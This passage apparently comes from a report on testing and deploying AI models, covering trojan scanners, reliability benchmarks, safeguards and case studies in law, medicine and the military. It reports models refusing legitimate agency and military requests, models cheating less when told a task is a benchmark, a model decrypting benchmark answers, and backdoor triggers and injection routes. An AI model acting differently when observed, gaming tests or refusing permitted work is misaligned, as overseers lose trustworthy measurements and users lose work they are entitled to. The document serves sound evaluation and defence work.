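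A tester can't count on a backdoor responding to strings that only resemble its trigger, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* treats such loose triggers as a general property of backdoored models, but Souly and colleagues trained a model that ignored strings similar to its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make a trigger more exact with extra training. And if the trigger is a topic or a situation, counting token sequences doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

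### What a scanner's result is worth

A scanner designed to find trojans provides better evidence than ordinary testing. Microsoft's found 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, a detection rate of 87.8%. Assume that it also flags 1% of clean models, and that 1 in 1,000 of the models a company might download has a trojan. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.001 × 0.878) / (0.001 × 0.878 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8%

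In 100,000 models, the scanner would catch 88 of the 100 with trojans and wrongly flag 999 clean ones. The assumed prevalence matters a great deal, and nobody knows the real one:

| Share of models with a trojan | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a trojan after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 810,000 |

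The first row might suit a model from a supplier the company already has reason to distrust. An 8% chance is still useful, because the scanner reports a candidate trigger with the alarm, so someone can try it and see what the model does.

The last column is probably too optimistic, because the 87.8% comes from models with the same fixed trigger. The scanner may do worse on a trigger like the one in Haselhorst and colleagues' Voldemort model. If only a fifth of real trojans were of the kind the scanner can find, and it missed the rest, a clean scan would lower the chance of a trojan from 1 in 1,000 to just 1 in 1,200.

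The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption as well. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few for the 3/n shortcut, so the exact formula is needed:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 21%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, points out that the formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 30%. If the rate were 21% and 1 in 1,000 models had a trojan, only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

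### Right once and right every time

One correct install command shows that an assistant can get the command right, but a company that lets the assistant run commands unattended needs it to be right every time. Even a small error rate leads to failures over many calls.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on easy questions. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. In one example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three got it right.

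They ran 18 models six times on every prompt. If c of n runs are correct, two scores describe what would happen in k runs drawn at random from them:

at least one of k correct = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all k correct = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five of six runs correct, any four of them include a correct one, so the first score is 100%. The second is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the second score across the four prompts of a family gives the chance that all 16 runs are correct.

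| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

All of these models got at least one of the 16 attempts right in nearly every family, so they seldom failed because they lacked the skill entirely. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts.

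If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, 97.8% accuracy per attempt would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, such consistent failures caused roughly half of the shortfall, and the rest came from prompts that a model sometimes got right. Repeating each prompt would expose these intermittent failures, but only more varied prompts would expose the consistent ones.

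These scores are not everyday error rates, because the researchers chose prompts that had made at least one of their calibration models fail, and the models had no tools. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little to a coding assistant that reads only text. On text-only families, the nine best models still ranged from 83% to 97%. More reasoning helped much more with symbolic tasks than with visual ones. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 attempts rose from 55% to 97.5% on maths and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

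The human comparison is also limited. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, but each person tried a prompt once and nobody tried the variants, so we don't know how often a person would get all 16 right.

### Models that recognise tests

This arithmetic assumes that a model treats a test request as it would the same request from a user. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats recognition and changes in safety behaviour as separate questions.

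In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test requests, only the others count as trials, and the limit on its error rate in use becomes

3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If a model recognises 90% of its tests, the upper limit that 3,000 clean trials place on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials place no limit on that rate. The model would then be much like one with a trojan triggered by the absence of any sign of testing.

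Evidence is mixed on how much real models change their behavior when they are tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they mention being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

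A test can make a model look worse than it is, perhaps because the model misunderstands what the tester wants. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models' compliance depends on whether they think a test concerns their abilities or their safety. A single figure for how often a model notices tests can't show this difference.

Newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment using a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the result holds more widely, a tester who labelled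 the task as a benchmark would see about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without the label.

Anthropic's own audits point the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because 43% could correspond to a large bias or to almost none.

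Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

If the coding assistant recognises a test, that probably weakens a clean result on deliberate misconduct more than a clean result on invented package names. A model that notices a test can refrain from cheating, but noticing doesn't give it facts it never learned. It could still search more carefully or decline to answer more often than it would for a user. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions one outside group that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as one of its methods,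 alongside monitoring during training and deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

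## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to deploy

Tests leave much uncertain, so a company that deploys a coding assistant relies on safeguards around the model to limit the damage from failures. Each safeguard is suited to particular causes of failure, and some make other kinds of failure worse.

### Matching safeguards to causes

Restricting a model's scope is the most dependable safeguard against failures on unfamiliar inputs. A company can limit its assistant to the languages and libraries that its tests covered, and pass other requests to a programmer. The software around the model should enforce this limit, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the model recognises out-of-scope requests, which is the ability most in doubt.

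Requests also change over time, so the company has to monitor them for drift. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares each type of request's share of the test, pᵢ, with its current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1. In the earlier example, internal code made up 1% of test requests and 5% of requests in deployment. That change gives an index of only 0.07, although the error rate rises from 2.4% to 3.9%. The formula doesn't account for how much worse the assistant does on internal code. A separate alarm on the number of requests involving internal code would have been more useful.

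Handing a request to a person also takes planning. The person needs the original request, the assistant's draft, the reason for the handover, and enough time to reject the draft. If false alarms fill the queue, reviewers will probably start approving drafts without reading them.

Fabrication calls for checks against a source outside the model, such as a package registry, a compiler or a database of court decisions. Asking the same model whether its answer is right is a much weaker check. Letting the model abstain helps when no source covers a question, but a strict confidence threshold also withholds many correct answers.

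To guard against trojans, a company can keep provenance records, which list where the weights, training data and accompanying files came from and who changed them. These records usually include a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Recomputing the hash would expose an edit to stored weights, like the one in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, unless the attacker could also replace the recorded hash. It would not expose a trojan that was already in the file when the developer first computed the hash.

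Limited permissions are more useful because they work even when nobody suspects the model. An assistant without cloud credentials can't leak them, whatever its trigger. Independent code review addresses the harm that permissions still allow, such as insecure code in a file the assistant is supposed to edit. The reviewer should not rely on the same model, because it would have the same trojan.

### When one safeguard weakens another

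Web search roughly halved one model's hallucination rate in the HalluHard tests, but it also puts text written by strangers into the model's input. A page that corrects an invented function name can also contain an injected instruction. The company can reduce this risk by using one model that can't run commands to read untrusted pages and pass only a package name and version number to the part of the system that can. An attacker can't fit a paragraph of instructions into a field that accepts only a package name, but could still supply the name of a malicious package.

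Updates involve a similar trade-off. A new version covers more recent libraries, but it needs new tests and could contain a trojan that the old one did not. A sensible compromise is to stay on a fixed version, test each replacement on the company's own requests, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

Fine-tuning an assistant on internal code makes that code more familiar to it, but also gives anyone who can edit the training files a way to plant a trojan. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a hidden behaviour, so adding many clean examples is not a reliable remedy.

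Refusing to install any package registered in the past 90 days would block many names that attackers registered after a model invented them. But if the rule also applied to new versions of established packages, it would delay urgent security fixes. A company could let a person approve exceptions, but an attacker might then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### A procedure for deciding

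Suggesting a line of code and running an install command carry different risks, so the company should decide separately about each action the assistant can take. Four questions matter most:

1. How much harm could one error do before anyone intervened?
2. Would someone notice the error, and could they reverse it?
3. Would an adversary gain from causing it?
4. Does the company have access to the model's weights and training records?

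For errors that nobody causes on purpose, the company can weigh the cost of a check against the harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, d the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of a review. Reviewing every action is worthwhile if

p × d × H > r

Suppose a bad package costs $50,000 to clean up, reviewers catch 80% of bad packages, and each review costs $5 in reviewer time. If one package in 1,000 is bad, a review saves $40 on average and is clearly worthwhile. If only one in 10,000 is bad, a review saves $4 on average, which is less than it costs.

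This calculation breaks down when an adversary is involved, because the adversary can raise p at a chosen moment. The company should then assume that the error will happen and concentrate on reducing H. The first three answers together suggest how much freedom to give the model:

| | Someone would notice and could reverse the error | The error could go unnoticed or be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary would gain | Let the model act, and check a sample | Have a person or an independent program check each action first |
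| An adversary would gain | Let the model act in an isolated environment | Isolate the model and also require approval; if the remaining harm is unacceptable, do not automate the action |

The fourth answer determines what evidence the company can collect. With the weights, it can scan for trojans and compare the model with an earlier version, and with training records it can check where suspicious behaviour came from. Good evidence can justify fewer reviews, but a clean scan should not move an action from the bottom row to the top, because current scanners miss many kinds of trojan.

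### The coding assistant, hosted or downloaded

Most code suggestions belong in the left-hand column. If the assistant invents a function, the program fails as soon as someone runs it, and the programmer can delete the line. But subtly insecure code runs normally, and an attacker could exploit it later. Changes to login or payment code therefore need independent review, while reviewing a sample of changes is enough for something like the layout of a report.

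Install commands belong in the bottom right-hand cell because a package can run code during installation, and if that code steals a password, nobody can undo the theft. The company can restrict the assistant to installing packages from an internal index of approved ones, on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. If the assistant requests a package that isn't on the index, a person checks the package's owner and age, and whether the project needs it.

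An index of this kind works against all three failures because it restricts which packages can be installed, whatever led the model to recommend them. Private libraries come from the company's own server, and the list excludes both invented names and packages that an attacker has planted in the model's recommendations. The index would not stop a compromised release of an approved package, such as the Microsoft releases on PyPI that stole credentials. Isolation limits the damage in that case.

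The company must also choose between a hosted model, which it uses through a provider's online service, and a downloaded model, which it runs itself.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | The provider decides, though some offer fixed versions | The model stays the same until the company replaces it |
| Scanning the weights | Only the provider can do it | The company can do it |
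| Training records | The provider has them but seldom shares them | Often incomplete, especially for a copy that someone has modified |
| Who could have planted a trojan | Anyone who could influence the provider's training data or weights | The same, plus anyone who modified the copy or its files |
| Confidential code | Goes to the provider | Can stay within the company |
| Response to a trojan | The provider repairs the model, or the company switches | The company has to find and replace every copy |

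A downloaded model is easier to inspect, but that helps only if someone has the skill and time to do it. A fixed version from an established provider is probably safer for a small company without a security team. A company with confidential code may prefer to download a model directly from its developer and verify the hash. A modified copy from an unknown account is the worst option for either company, since it adds a possible attacker and usually lacks reliable records. The limits on install commands should be the same in every case.

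### Court filings

Fabricated citations are the best-documented failure of generative AI in professional work. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated AI content, usually fake citations. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to the software vendor Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Some of the 729 additional cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

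An error rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The count leaves out fabrications that no court noticed, and it includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It could also grow even as models improve, since more lawyers may be using AI and judges may be checking citations more often.

*Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, shows why a check has to come from outside the model. The lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases.

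Specialised research tools help, but their output still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

Anyone who looks up a wrong citation can fairly easily notice the error and usually correct it before filing. Under the procedure above, a lawyer can reasonably use AI for research but should check every citation, since even one fabrication can harm a client.

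### A medical deployment with measured errors

Medical errors are harder to reverse, so the order in which the clinician and the model work is important. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians saw patients and recorded their decisions as usual. A language model then checked the records and warned the clinicians about possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do.

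The study compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, and independent physicians checked a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most errors remained. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

The result supports using a model as a second reader, at least in similar clinics. If the model invents a problem, the clinician loses time investigating it but doesn't automatically give the wrong treatment. If the model wrote the first diagnosis, the same invention could anchor the clinician's thinking. The headline figures measure errors in care, not the accuracy of individual warnings, so a hospital would still need to know how often the warnings were wrong. A clinic with different diseases or drugs should also repeat the measurements,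 because its patients may be out of distribution for the tool.

Refusals can cause trouble in medicine too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards were designed for the general public, and the model refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

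### Military decisions

A military model has to answer questions about violence that a public chatbot might refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on three US sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. In one question, an attack on an important target will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if feasible precautions are taken and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

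Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Refusals were rare overall, but DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of the twelve categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when soldiers may fire. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" triggered the models' safety training.

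The benchmark counts every refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for questions about published rules, but in a real operation a refusal may be better than a confident wrong answer if a person can take over in time. Most of the models are also old or small, partly because the researchers wanted to represent systems that run on limited hardware.

A high score on the test is a weak reason to deploy a model, because each question states the facts and offers three answers, one of them correct. The test doesn't measure how a model advising a commander would deal with missing or false reports, or whether it would invent a fact and then apply the right rule to it.

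A model that knows the rules may also still behave badly in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five models control countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The finding is a reason to run such simulations on current models, but it isn't evidence of how they would act, because the five models tested are now out of date.

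The policy advice is similar to the safeguards described above. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a clear scope for each system and training for the people who use it. It also warns about biased data and officers trusting a system's output too readily. Unlike summarising a maintenance manual, targeting decisions belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the earlier table, because a death is permanent and an enemy would gain from misleading the model.

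### The dispute over Anthropic's influence on Claude

A vendor can also insist on limits to how its model is used. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, partly because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded in March 2026 by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

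The dispute was about what Anthropic could do as a vendor, and neither court found a trojan in Claude. A department memo argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to its order, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Claude's weights stay fixed, and Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies test before approving. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

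Judge Rita Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company had not received the hearing it was due beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling in detail. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

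Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". It accepted that Anthropic's influence over future versions was a security risk, even if the company had no access to the deployed one. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

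Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could make ordinary licence terms a security risk. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises the August decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

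The two courts disagree mainly about whether the power to shape the next version counts as a risk when there is no sign of sabotage. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The department's technical concern is reasonable. The California court noted that the government's record didn't explain why testing each model before deployment would be insufficient. One explanation is that such tests can easily miss a trojan. But that is true of models from every company, including any that replaces Anthropic. It supports using fixed versions, limited permissions and a second supplier for all such models, and it gives no reason to think that Claude in particular is compromised. The technical evidence can't settle whether the 2018 law allows the government to exclude one vendor on these grounds.

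Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three earlier cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

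### How official texts divide the failures

Official guidance groups these failures differently depending on its purpose. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, covers risks of any origin, while the adversarial machine-learning taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

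| Failure | NIST generative AI profile | NIST attack taxonomy | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution failure | No separate category | Outside its scope unless an attacker causes it | Robustness, and accuracy over the system's lifetime |
| Hallucination | Confabulation | Outside its scope | Accuracy, though the article doesn't use the word hallucination |
| Trojan | Information security, and risks from suppliers | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Cybersecurity |
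| Prompt injection | Information security | A separate type of attack | Cybersecurity |

The NIST profile has no category for unfamiliar inputs, but its warning against judging a model's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests is useful for them too. It also recommends checking the sources and citations in a model's output before deployment and during use. For generative models, the NIST attack taxonomy treats poisoning as a supply-chain problem, which directs attention to where the data and weights came from. Both documents are voluntary.

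Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not set a maximum error rate. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, but it could be if a company used it to evaluate its programmers, because the Act lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

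As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses on that list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A provider should confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around them.
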